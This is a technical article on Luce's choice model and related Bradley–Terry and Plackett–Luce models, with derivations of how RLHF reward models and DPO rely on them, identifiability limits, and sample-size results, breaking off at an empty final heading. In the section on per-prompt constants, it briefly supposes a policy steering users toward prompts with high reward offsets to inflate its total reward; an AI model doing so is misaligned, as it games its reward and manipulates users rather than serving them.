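# Luce's choice model and learning rewards from human choices

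## What is Luce's choice model, and why do reward models use it?

Luce's choice model describes mathematically how people choose one option from several. It gives each option a positive weight, and the probability that a person picks an option is that option's weight divided by the total weight of all available options. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from a condition on choice probabilities. Economists call it the multinomial logit (MNL), while neuroscientists and machine learning researchers call it softmax. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that anyone who runs a logistic regression on choice data relies on the model, knowingly or not.

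More recently, developers have used Luce's model to train language models. They show people several responses to the same prompt, ask which is best, and fit a network, called the reward model, that gives each response a number. They then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. To fit the reward model, they need a rule that connects the numbers to the choices, and they usually use Luce's. Most of what theorists can prove about learning from such choices therefore depends on people choosing roughly according to Luce's formula. But according to a tribute on Decision Science News, Luce proposed the condition as a simple theory with testable consequences and did not regard it as the correct theory of choice.

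### From constant odds to weights

Write $P(a \mid S)$ for the chance that a person picks option $a$ from the set $S$. Luce's axiom requires that, for any two options $a$ and $b$ and any set $S$ that contains both,

$$\frac{P(a \mid S)}{P(b \mid S)} = \frac{P(a \mid \{a,b\})}{P(b \mid \{a,b\})}.$$

In Luce's model, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is in the set. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks, they must still do so when juice is added. Juice may reduce how often they pick each, but only by the same proportion.

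The derivation also needs every option to have some chance of winning, a condition that the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of course notes, lists as a second axiom called positivity. Now pick any option $r$ as a benchmark and define the weight of every other option as its odds against the benchmark:

$$v(a) = \frac{P(a \mid \{a,r\})}{P(r \mid \{a,r\})}, \qquad v(r) = 1.$$

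Take any set $S$ and add $r$ to it if it is missing. By the axiom, the odds of $a$ against $r$ in the enlarged set are $v(a)$ and those of $b$ against $r$ are $v(b)$, so the odds of $a$ against $b$ are $v(a)/v(b)$. Taking $r$ out again leaves those odds alone. The probabilities in $S$ are therefore proportional to the weights, and since they add up to one,

$$P(a \mid S) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}.$$

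Conversely, the formula implies the axiom, because the sum cancels from the ratio of any two choice probabilities. The weights have no absolute scale, so doubling all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, and using a different benchmark only changes the unit. If we define the utility of $a$ as $u(a) = \log v(a)$, the probability of choosing $a$ is proportional to $\exp(u(a))$.

Suppose three responses A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. A rater (a person who judges responses for training) picks A with probability 4/7, B with 2/7 and C with 1/7. If the choice is only between A and B, the rater picks A with probability 2/3. The odds of A against B are two to one in both cases, so C's 1/7 probability is split between A and B in the same ratio.

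### The same formula from noisy utilities

There is an older picture of choice, due to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which an option has a fixed value but the value a person perceives fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The person perceives $u(a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is random noise, and takes the option for which the sum is largest. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. If instead the noise terms are independent and each follows the Gumbel distribution, $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$, the choice probabilities are exactly Luce's. The economist Daniel McFadden made this the basis of applied work on consumer choice. (Names vary: McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, calls the distribution "Weibull", and psychologists have called it the double exponential. They mean the same curve.)

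The proof is short. Gumbel noise is minus the logarithm of an exponential random variable, so write $\varepsilon(a) = -\log Y(a)$ with $Y(a)$ exponential at rate 1. The option with the largest $u(a) - \log Y(a)$ is the option with the smallest $Y(a)/v(a)$, where $v(a) = \exp(u(a))$ as before. Each $Y(a)/v(a)$ behaves like the waiting time on an alarm clock that goes off at rate $v(a)$, and the rater picks whichever option's clock rings first. The chance that this is $a$'s clock is

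$$\int_0^\infty v(a)\,e^{-v(a)t} \prod_{b \ne a} e^{-v(b)t}\,dt = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in S} v(b)}.$$

Whether noise other than Gumbel noise can also produce Luce's model depends on how many options people see at once. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, answered this question for independent and identically distributed noise terms. When people choose between two options, only the difference between the two noise terms affects the choice, and Luce's model requires that difference to follow a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise meets this requirement, but so does a distribution constructed by the mathematician R. G. Laha that is neither a Gumbel nor the mirror image of one. If the experiment covers every subset of three or more options, only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's model.

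So two populations of raters could agree on every pairwise probability and still choose differently when shown three options. A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons cannot tell them apart. The problem is worse if the noise isn't assumed to be independent across options because, as Yellott observed, adding the same random shift to every option changes no choices. No amount of choice data can therefore recover the distribution of correlated noise.

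Yellott also offered a reason why Gumbel noise should be special. Suppose a person chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then faces a table with ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every number of copies. This requirement is much weaker than Luce's axiom, but the two assumptions together, about copies and about noise, imply the full axiom. Each option must be copied the same number of times, because under Luce's formula adding a second cup of coffee alone raises the chance of choosing coffee.

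### Pairs and rankings

When the set holds two options, Luce's formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{\exp(u(a))}{\exp(u(a)) + \exp(u(b))} = \sigma(u(a) - u(b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on the playing strengths of competitors, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry put into its modern form in 1952. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. The gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

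For rankings, the Plackett–Luce model treats the order as a series of choices. The rater picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on down. If $\tau(k)$ is the option in place $k$ of a ranking of $K$ options,

$$P(\tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp(u(\tau(k)))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(u(\tau(j)))}.$$

If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21. Luce's axiom alone doesn't justify multiplying these probabilities, because it covers only single choices, not how people combine them into a ranking. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen point out in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that Luce needed a separate Ranking Postulate for this step. The formula, known as the Plackett–Luce model, follows more directly if the rater draws one utility with Gumbel noise for each option and sorts the options by these utilities.

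It matters whether the rater starts with the best response or the worst. Suppose the same rater has to name the *worst* of the three responses and picks the one with the lowest noisy utility. Adding up the Plackett–Luce rankings that end in each response, C comes last with probability 64/105, B with 30/105 and A with 11/105. The odds of naming C rather than A are therefore almost six to one, but they are four to one when A and C are the only options. So the rater's choices of the worst violate IIA, even though the same rater's choices of the best obey it. Luce proved that no noise distribution satisfies the axiom for both kinds of choice, except in the trivial case where all options are equally attractive. Yellott explains this result by the lopsided shape of the Gumbel curve. Under this model, a labelling interface in which raters strike out the bad responses first would produce data that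 Plackett–Luce does not fit.

### How a reward model enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a language model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), still describes the form RLHF took several years ago. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers. They then sample responses, usually from the fine-tuned model, to a set of prompts and have raters compare them. Next they fit a reward model $r(x,y)$ to these comparisons. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number that stands in for the response's utility. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score well.

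Researchers have collected these comparisons in several formats. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), whose experiments involved no language, people watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and said which they preferred. If they judged the clips equally good, each received half a vote, and pairs that people could not compare were excluded. The paper presents its loss as the Bradley–Terry model and cites Luce's rule as the general case. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four responses, so the effort of reading each prompt was spread over more options. The largest of these efforts was InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and the reward model used about 33,000 prompts.

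Whatever the format, developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters until the choices that raters actually made are as probable as possible. For pairs, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, this amounts to minimising

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the comparisons in the data. If the reward model currently puts A at log 4 and B at log 2, it predicts a win for A with probability 2/3. A rater who does pick A adds −log(2/3), about 0.41, to the loss. A rater who picks B adds −log(1/3), about 1.10, and pushes the two rewards closer together.

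With $K$ responses on show the likelihood depends on what the rater reports. Winner feedback names only the best response, and its loss is Luce's formula with a logarithm in front:

$$L_{\text{win}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(r(x,y_w))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(r(x,y_j))}\right].$$

Ranking feedback puts all $K$ in order, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the Plackett–Luce product. With $r_k$ for the reward of the response that the rater put in place $k$, it comes to

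$$L_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \Big(\log \sum_{j \ge k} e^{r_j} \;-\; r_k\Big)\right].$$

Both reduce to the pairwise loss when $K = 2$. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the ranking version. InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and averaged the pairwise loss over them, a shortcut known as rank-breaking.

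All these losses depend only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so they don't determine where zero is. The InstructGPT team had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the rewards so that the human-written demonstrations scored zero on average.

In the last stage the policy $\pi$ is adjusted to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

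The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after training on demonstrations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because a reward model is only accurate on the kind of text it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that without the penalty, the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

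### Direct preference optimization uses the same likelihood

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Two steps of algebra show that their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), still relies on the choice model, even though no reward appears in its loss.

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

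where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. (This is Luce's formula once more, with the policy in the place of the rater and all possible responses as the set.) To solve for the reward, write $h_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how much likelier, on a log scale, a policy makes a response than the reference policy does. Then

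$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[h_{\pi_r}(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Now substitute this into the pairwise loss. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the difference, and what remains is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\pi(x,y_w) - h_\pi(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood with the reward written in terms of the policy. We can check this with the running example. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce A, B and C, and $\beta$ is 1/2, dividing the rewards by $\beta$ squares the weights to 16, 4 and 1, so the best policy produces A with probability 16/21 and B with probability 4/21. The log of the ratio of these probabilities is log 4. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives log 2, and $\sigma(\log 2)$ is 2/3, the probability that raters prefer A to B. The same substitution works for Plackett–Luce rankings.

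Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under this change of variables, every reward function, up to a shift for each prompt, corresponds to some policy, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. A network of limited size may not be able to represent that policy, and optimisation can go differently in the two methods. But DPO relies on the same assumption about raters as an explicit reward model does, so removing the reward model does not help if that assumption is wrong.

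### Three assumptions in one formula

The claim about raters is really three claims, which can fail separately.

Under IIA, a rater's choices can be as random as one likes, as long as the odds between two responses stay the same when a third is added. Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting uses a different condition with the same name. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes social choice theory as the study of rules that combine many voters' ballots into one result. Arrow's condition requires that the group's ranking of A against B depend only on how each voter ranks A against B. For example, a Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second. If three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two voters then move C above A, B wins by 7 to 6, even though no voter has changed their ranking of A against B. This violates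 Arrow's condition but has no bearing on Luce's, which concerns the probabilities with which people choose from different sets.

Shared utility is the assumption that one function $r$ describes all the raters, so that any disagreement between them is noise. Without this assumption, IIA can fail for the pool even if it holds for each rater. Suppose half the raters give A, B and C the weights 9, 1 and 9, and the other half give them 1, 9 and 1. Each rater obeys Luce's axiom, and the pool splits evenly between A and B when those are the only options. But when C is added, A gets about 28% of the choices and B about 44%.

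Choice data can easily hide such a split. McFadden noted that a single person whose utilities fluctuate at random is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utilities, each of whom chooses once. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard, a rater would pick the favoured response about 84% of the time. This could be because every rater has the same utilities and makes a mistake in 16% of cases, or because 16% of raters firmly hold the opposite view. These two cases call for very different policies, but we can't tell them apart with only one judgement per rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats the pooled fit as a social-choice assumption. When raters differ, the single score reflects a rule for weighing them against each other, and that rule depends on who judged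 what and on the loss function.

Assuming logistic noise fixes the scale of the rewards. For pairs, the exact shape of the curve hardly matters; a table in Luce's monograph shows that his model and Thurstone's, which assumes normal noise, make almost identical predictions. The assumption that the noise has the same spread everywhere matters more. The reward model measures gaps in units of noise, so if raters hurry through long responses and judge them less consistently, a real difference in quality between two long responses will come out as a small difference in reward.

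The scale also matters because the policy maximises an average. Compare a policy that always produces B with one that produces A half the time and C the other half. With utilities of log 4, log 2 and 0 for A, B and C, both policies have an expected reward of log 2. Averaging the weights themselves gives 2 for the first policy and 2.5 for the second. Luce's axiom is consistent with both calculations because it establishes only that the weights exist. Averaging their logarithms is a further assumption that no set of choices among single responses can confirm.

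## If the model is true, what can choices reveal?

Suppose for now that raters choose exactly as Luce's formula describes and all share one utility function. Even unlimited choice data would not fully determine that function. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, and utilities are not quite identifiable in this sense. How much that matters depends on what the developer does next, because two different reward functions can train the same policy.

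### Differences, and the graph that connects them

Under Luce's model, the log-odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are $u(a) - u(b)$, so choices reveal differences between utilities but not their overall level.

Raters don't have to compare every pair of options to reveal every difference in utility. If they compare A with B and B with C, the difference between A and C is the sum of the other two differences. In general, we can draw a comparison graph with a node for each option and an edge between any two options that raters compared. If a path joins two options, the log-odds along it add up to the difference between their utilities. But if the graph falls into two separate pieces, we can add any constant to all the utilities in one piece without changing the choice probabilities for any compared pair, so each piece has its own free constant.

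When the graph is connected, only one constant is left, and researchers set it by convention. They might give one option a utility of zero, or make the utilities add up to zero. Fang and colleagues state the general rule that a constraint $\sum_i b_i u_i = 0$ is enough as long as the coefficients $b_i$ don't sum to zero. (The constraint $u_1 - u_2 = 0$ breaks the rule. It leaves the level free, and it says something about the raters that may be false.)

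### When the best-fitting utilities run off to infinity

With a finite sample, maximum likelihood can fail to give an answer even on a connected graph. Suppose raters make six comparisons among four responses. A and B beat each other once, and so do C and D. A also beats C, and B beats D. Every response has now lost at least once. Give A and B the weight $v$, and C and D the weight 1. The four comparisons inside the two pairs each have probability 1/2 and the other two each have probability $v/(1+v)$, so the likelihood is

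$$\frac{1}{16}\left(\frac{v}{1+v}\right)^2.$$

The likelihood is 1/64 at $v=1$, 1/36 at $v=2$ and 1/25 at $v=4$. Each doubling of $v$ brings it closer to 1/16, but no finite weights reach that value, because each evenly split pair contributes a factor of at most 1/4 and each of the other comparisons contributes a factor less than 1. A program that maximises the likelihood will keep widening the gap between the two groups' weights until it reaches its iteration limit.

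In 1957, Lester Ford found the exact condition for avoiding this. As stated in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004), it requires that however we divide the options into two groups, some member of the second group has beaten some member of the first. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, we must be able to get from any option to any other by following arrows. In the example, no arrow leads from C or D back to A or B. Hunter's proof shows that once we have fixed the level, a connected graph guarantees at most one best-fitting set of utilities, and Ford's condition guarantees at least one.

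If D also beats B once, all the estimates become finite, and the fitted odds are about 1.54 to one for A over B, for B over D and for D over C. Without that win, the model can still make some predictions. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show that when arrows lead from one option to another but not back, the fitted probability that one beats the other is exactly 1. The model would therefore predict that A always beats D, although raters never compared the two.

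*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that nobody can check Ford's condition before the results are in. But if Luce's model is true, every option has some chance of beating every other, so raters who keep repeating the comparisons on a connected graph will eventually produce any wins the condition still requires.

The same condition applies to rankings, with "beats" meaning "places above". Hunter fitted the Plackett–Luce model to the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, but first had to drop four of the 87 drivers because they had come last in every race they entered. Adding a penalty on large utilities, or a prior distribution, always gives finite estimates. But in the example with no upset, the strength of the penalty would determine the estimated gap between the two groups, since the comparisons put no upper limit on it.

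### Every prompt has its own zero

For a reward model, the nodes of the comparison graph are pairs of a prompt and a response. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so no edge ever joins two prompts, and the graph has at least as many pieces as there are prompts. If $r(x,y)$ fits the data, then so does

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

for any function $f$ of the prompt. A reward model may give 3 to an answer about tax law and 1 to a limerick, but no rater ever said that the tax answer was better.

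Ford's condition also fails for nearly every prompt. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at a time, and the top response in a single ranking never loses a comparison. If each response had its own free utility parameter, the best fit would make the top response's utility infinite. Reward models give sensible answers only because they use the same parameters for all prompts.

This is easiest to see with a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ features of the prompt and response and $\theta$ holds their weights. The log-odds of $y$ over $y'$ are $\theta \cdot z$, with

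$$z = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y').$$

Choices identify $\theta$ if and only if the difference vectors $z$ from all the comparisons span the $d$-dimensional space, or equivalently, $\sum z z^\top$ is invertible. If the vectors don't span the space, some nonzero vector $w$ is perpendicular to all of them, and $\theta + w$ gives the same choice probabilities as $\theta$.

Suppose the two features are length, in hundreds of words, and the number of citations. At one prompt, the first response is 100 words longer with the same number of citations, and raters prefer it by two to one. At a second prompt, the first response is 100 words longer and has one more citation, and raters prefer it by six to one. The weights must then be log 2 for length and log 3 for citations. Both prompts are needed to determine both weights. The model then predicts odds of three to one at a third prompt, where the responses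 differ only by one citation. If longer responses always had proportionally more citations, the difference vectors would all lie on one line, and choices could identify only the joint effect of the two features. A feature of the prompt alone, such as its topic, drops out of every difference, so choices can't determine its weight.

The earlier result about graphs is a special case of the span condition. Suppose each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for the others. Then the differences span everything except the common shift exactly when the graph is connected.

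Ford's condition also applies here. With each $z$ written as winner minus loser, the estimate of $\theta$ exists and is unique if no nonzero $w$ satisfies $w \cdot z \ge 0$ in every comparison. Butler and Whelan take this from a 1984 result by Albert and Anderson on logistic regression. A large network that orders every training pair correctly violates a version of the same condition, because doubling all its rewards lowers the loss. The size of its rewards then depends on when the developer stops training and how heavily they penalise large weights.

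A linear model with shared features and known weights gives every response a definite reward, but it settles the constants only because its formula has no separate term for each prompt. Adding such a term would fit the choices equally well. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other ways to anchor the rewards, which are to subtract an average reward or to use the response "I don't know" as a fixed reference point. Both are conventions. With the second, a reward measures how much better a response is than declining to answer, but raters may mind a refusal far more at one prompt than at another.

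Choices reveal less about the reward if it is assigned to single tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) rather than whole responses. We can add to each token's reward the value of $\Phi$ after the token minus its value before, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text so far that is zero once the response is complete. Over a whole response these additions sum to $-\Phi(x)$, which depends only on the prompt $x$. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that all such token rewards lead to the same choices and the same optimal policy, provided that raters compare finished responses to a common prompt. So we can't tell from the choices how much each token contributed to a response's reward.

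*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar theorem for agents that act over many steps. In its setting, raters also compare runs that begin in different starting states, which forces $\Phi$ to take the same value at every start. For a language model, this would mean asking raters whether the tax answer is better than the limerick. With unlimited data, such questions would reduce the many constants to one.

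### Doubling the utilities or halving the noise

Let $s$ be the spread of a rater's noise, so that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{s}\right).$$

Choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of utility to noise. Raters who care twice as much about every difference choose with the same probabilities as raters whose judgement is half as noisy. Reward models set $s$ to 1. To estimate $s$, a developer would need some responses with known utilities, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes.

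Choices can still show which of two raters is noisier. If one prefers A to B 80% of the time and the other 67%, their log-odds are log 4 and log 2, so the second rater is twice as noisy. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) uses this method to estimate every rater's noise up to a common factor. The method works only if the raters share one utility, because a rater who likes A less would make the same choices as a noisier one.

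Noise hides the scale, but it also reveals the relative sizes of the gaps in reward, which perfectly consistent choices cannot. Raters who always pick A over B and B over C reveal only the order. If they instead pick A over B 67% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the second gap is about three times the first. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisy comparisons determine strictly more about a reward than noiseless ones. They treat $s$ as known, so they don't list scale among the ambiguities for noisy comparisons. They warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If the noise is not logistic, or if its spread varies from pair to pair, the same percentages imply different gaps.

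Some researchers therefore look for evidence of preference strength outside the choices. People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger, so in *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) sort each rater's comparisons by response time and fit a reward model to both that order and the choices. They note that, under suitable assumptions, a ranking of comparisons by preference strength is enough to determine the utilities up to a shift and a change of scale.

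### Which ambiguities change the policy?

According to Skalse and colleagues, an ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well produce the same result in the intended use.

In RLHF, that result is the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty. The table shows this policy for the three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, when $\beta$ is 1/2 and the reference policy produces each response equally often.

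| Change to the rewards | Weights of A, B, C | Predicted choice of A over B, with noise fixed at 1 | Policy's probabilities for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 1 | 67% | 76%, 19%, 5% |
| Add log 8 to each | 32, 16, 8 | 67% | 76%, 19%, 5% |
| Double each | 16, 4, 1 | 80% | 94%, 6%, 0.4% |
| Raise B's reward to log 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 57% | 62%, 35%, 4% |

Adding a constant $f(x)$ to the rewards at each prompt doesn't change the optimal policy in standard RLHF, because the constant cancels when the policy's probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any $f(x)$. The constant does matter if the developer compares rewards across prompts, for example by keeping every response that scores above a fixed threshold as training data.

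The constant $f$ can also matter in a conversation of several turns, because the second prompt includes the policy's first answer and so the policy partly controls $f$. If the developer adds up the rewards from all turns, the policy can increase its total by steering users toward prompts that happen to have a high constant, even though the raters' choices didn't determine that constant.

Changing the scale does change the policy. The formula for the best policy, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) rewrites it, says that the log-odds between two responses equal their log-odds under the reference policy plus

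$$\frac{r(x,y) - r(x,y')}{\beta}.$$

Doubling all rewards therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. When the penalty is weak, small reward gaps have a large effect. With $\beta$ at 0.02, for example, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 150. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point about small errors in the reward model.

Developers usually choose $\beta$ by trying several values, so they can compensate for an unknown overall scale without learning what it is. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that the coefficient in DPO's loss is the KL coefficient divided by the raters' noise. A setting of 0.1 could mean a KL coefficient of 0.1 with noise of 1, or a KL coefficient of 0.2 with noise of 2, and the fitted policy would be the same.

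That applies to the exact optimum, and real training runs may stop well short of it. Kruzhilov trained a small Qwen3 model with DPO at a fixed learning rate. In theory, a smaller coefficient lets the policy move further from the reference. But the coefficient also multiplies the gradient, so the model barely moved at the smallest settings. The KL divergence peaked at 0.83 per token with a coefficient of 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at 0.01.

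A single value of $\beta$ can't compensate for a scale that varies between prompts. If raters care as much about medical answers as about recipes but judge them with twice as much noise, the policy behaves as if $\beta$ were twice as high for medical prompts and stays closer to the reference policy there.

In the last row of the table, the gaps between rewards change but their order doesn't. A is still the best response, and a policy with almost no penalty would choose it nearly every time under either set of rewards. But at $\beta = 1/2$, B's share rises from 19% to 35%. Under Luce's model, enough data would rule this change out, since raters would prefer A to B 57% of the time instead of 67%. Noiseless raters would make the same choices under both sets of rewards, so no amount of their data would rule it out.

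The loss function can have a similar effect. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives each pair its own scale factor while fitting the reward model, so the log-odds no longer rise in proportion to the reward difference. It argues that the usual proportional rule may work poorly for policy training. Two developers who fit rewards to the same choices with different losses could therefore agree on the best response to every prompt and still train different policies.

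Even without a KL penalty, knowing the order of outcomes is not always enough to find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback they study identify an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but noiseless comparisons don't when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an assistant can either give a safe, mediocre answer or attempt one that is usually excellent and occasionally harmful. Whether the attempt is worth it depends on how much worse the harmful answer is, and a ranking of the three outcomes doesn't reveal that.

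## How many comparisons does a reward model need?

The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on which pairs raters see. A developer can measure the utility gap between two similar responses fairly well from a hundred comparisons, but learns little beyond which response is better if one is good and the other is terrible.

### The information in one comparison

Let $\Delta$ be the utility gap between two responses and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the chance that the better one wins. Write $y = 1$ if it wins and $y = 0$ if it loses. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\Delta$ is $y - p$, and the variance of this derivative, $p(1-p)$, is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely data determine a parameter. After $T$ comparisons of the same pair, the estimated gap has a standard error of about

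$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T\,p(1-p)}}.$$

At a gap of 0, the information per comparison is 0.25, so 100 comparisons give a standard error of 0.2. At a gap of 4, the better response wins 98.2% of the time and the information per comparison is about 0.018, so 100 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.75. Reducing it to 0.2 would take about 1,400 comparisons. The estimate at this gap depends on the few comparisons that the worse response wins. If it wins one of 100, the estimated gap is 4.6, and if it wins three, the estimated gap is 3.5. About 16% of the time it wins none, and the estimate is infinite.

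When the utility gap $\Delta$ is large, $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-\Delta}$, so each extra unit of gap multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 2.7. Most theorems in this area have to hold for every reward parameter of size at most $B$, including one that makes every comparison as lopsided as possible, so they contain a factor that is exponential in $B$.

When the gap between two responses' rewards is 4, ten comparisons are almost always enough to see which response is better. The size of such a large gap is hard to measure, though, and a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the size as well as the order.

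### Separate items

The oldest results treat $N$ items as unrelated, each with its own utility. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, estimate the weights with a random walk. A walker on the comparison graph steps from item $i$ to item $j$ with probability proportional to how often $j$ beat $i$, and otherwise stays put. The share of time the walker spends at each item in the long run is the estimate of its weight. This works because, under Luce's model,

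$$v(i)\,\frac{v(j)}{v(i)+v(j)} = v(j)\,\frac{v(i)}{v(i)+v(j)},$$

so a walker whose time is divided in proportion to the weights moves from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$.

If the pairs are random, slightly more than order $N \log N$ comparisons bring the relative error close to zero. With fewer, the random graph will probably leave some items unconnected. For other graphs, the number of comparisons needed grows with $1/\xi^2$, where $\xi$ is the spectral gap, a measure of how quickly the position of a random walk on the graph stops depending on where it started.

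Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* how the error of maximum likelihood depends on the graph, and proved that on the best graphs no other method improves on it by more than a constant factor. The table gives their rates for $T$ comparisons, without constants. The last column follows from dividing the total error by $N$.

| Pairs that raters compare | Squared error summed over items | Comparisons needed for a fixed average error |
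|---|---|---|
| Every pair equally often | $N^2/T$ | $N$ |
| One central item against each of the others | $N^2/T$ | $N$ |
| Each item against the next in a line | between $N^3/T$ and $N^4/T$ | between $N^2$ and $N^3$ |
| All pairs within two halves, plus one pair across | between $N^3/T$ and $N^4/T$ | between $N^2$ and $N^3$ |

On the line, errors accumulate from one link to the next. The last design is bad because only one pair joins its two halves. With 100 items it has 2,451 pairs, so if raters make 10,000 comparisons, only about four involve that pair. Those four comparisons determine the level of 50 items relative to the other 50. Asking raters for numerical scores instead of comparisons would change only the constants in these rates.

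When developers can choose which pairs to compare, choosing at random works well. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) proved in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* that random assignment comes within a factor of $\log N$ of the best possible design.

All three papers assume that utilities lie in a limited range, and their guarantees weaken quickly as that range widens. In Negahban and colleagues' bound, the error grows as the 5/2 power of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights, which is exponential in the range of utilities. They suggest treating this ratio as a constant, because an item with a much larger weight would always win and could be set aside. Hajek and colleagues' bound for pairs contains the factor $(1+e^{2b})^2$ when utilities lie between $-b$ and $b$. Raising $b$ from 0 to 2 makes that bound about 770 times larger. Yet the standard error calculated above rose less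 than fourfold between a gap of 0 and a gap of 4, the largest that $b=2$ allows. These theorems show how the error changes with $N$ and $T$, but their constants are far too large to use for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

The results about graphs also rely on the logistic form. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) considers a weaker model in which the better item wins every comparison with the same fixed probability. A connected graph is then no longer enough. If raters only compare a central item with each of the others, any two items worse than the central one lose to it equally often, so no amount of data shows which is better. Under Luce's model, the worse of the two would lose more often.

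### From items to features

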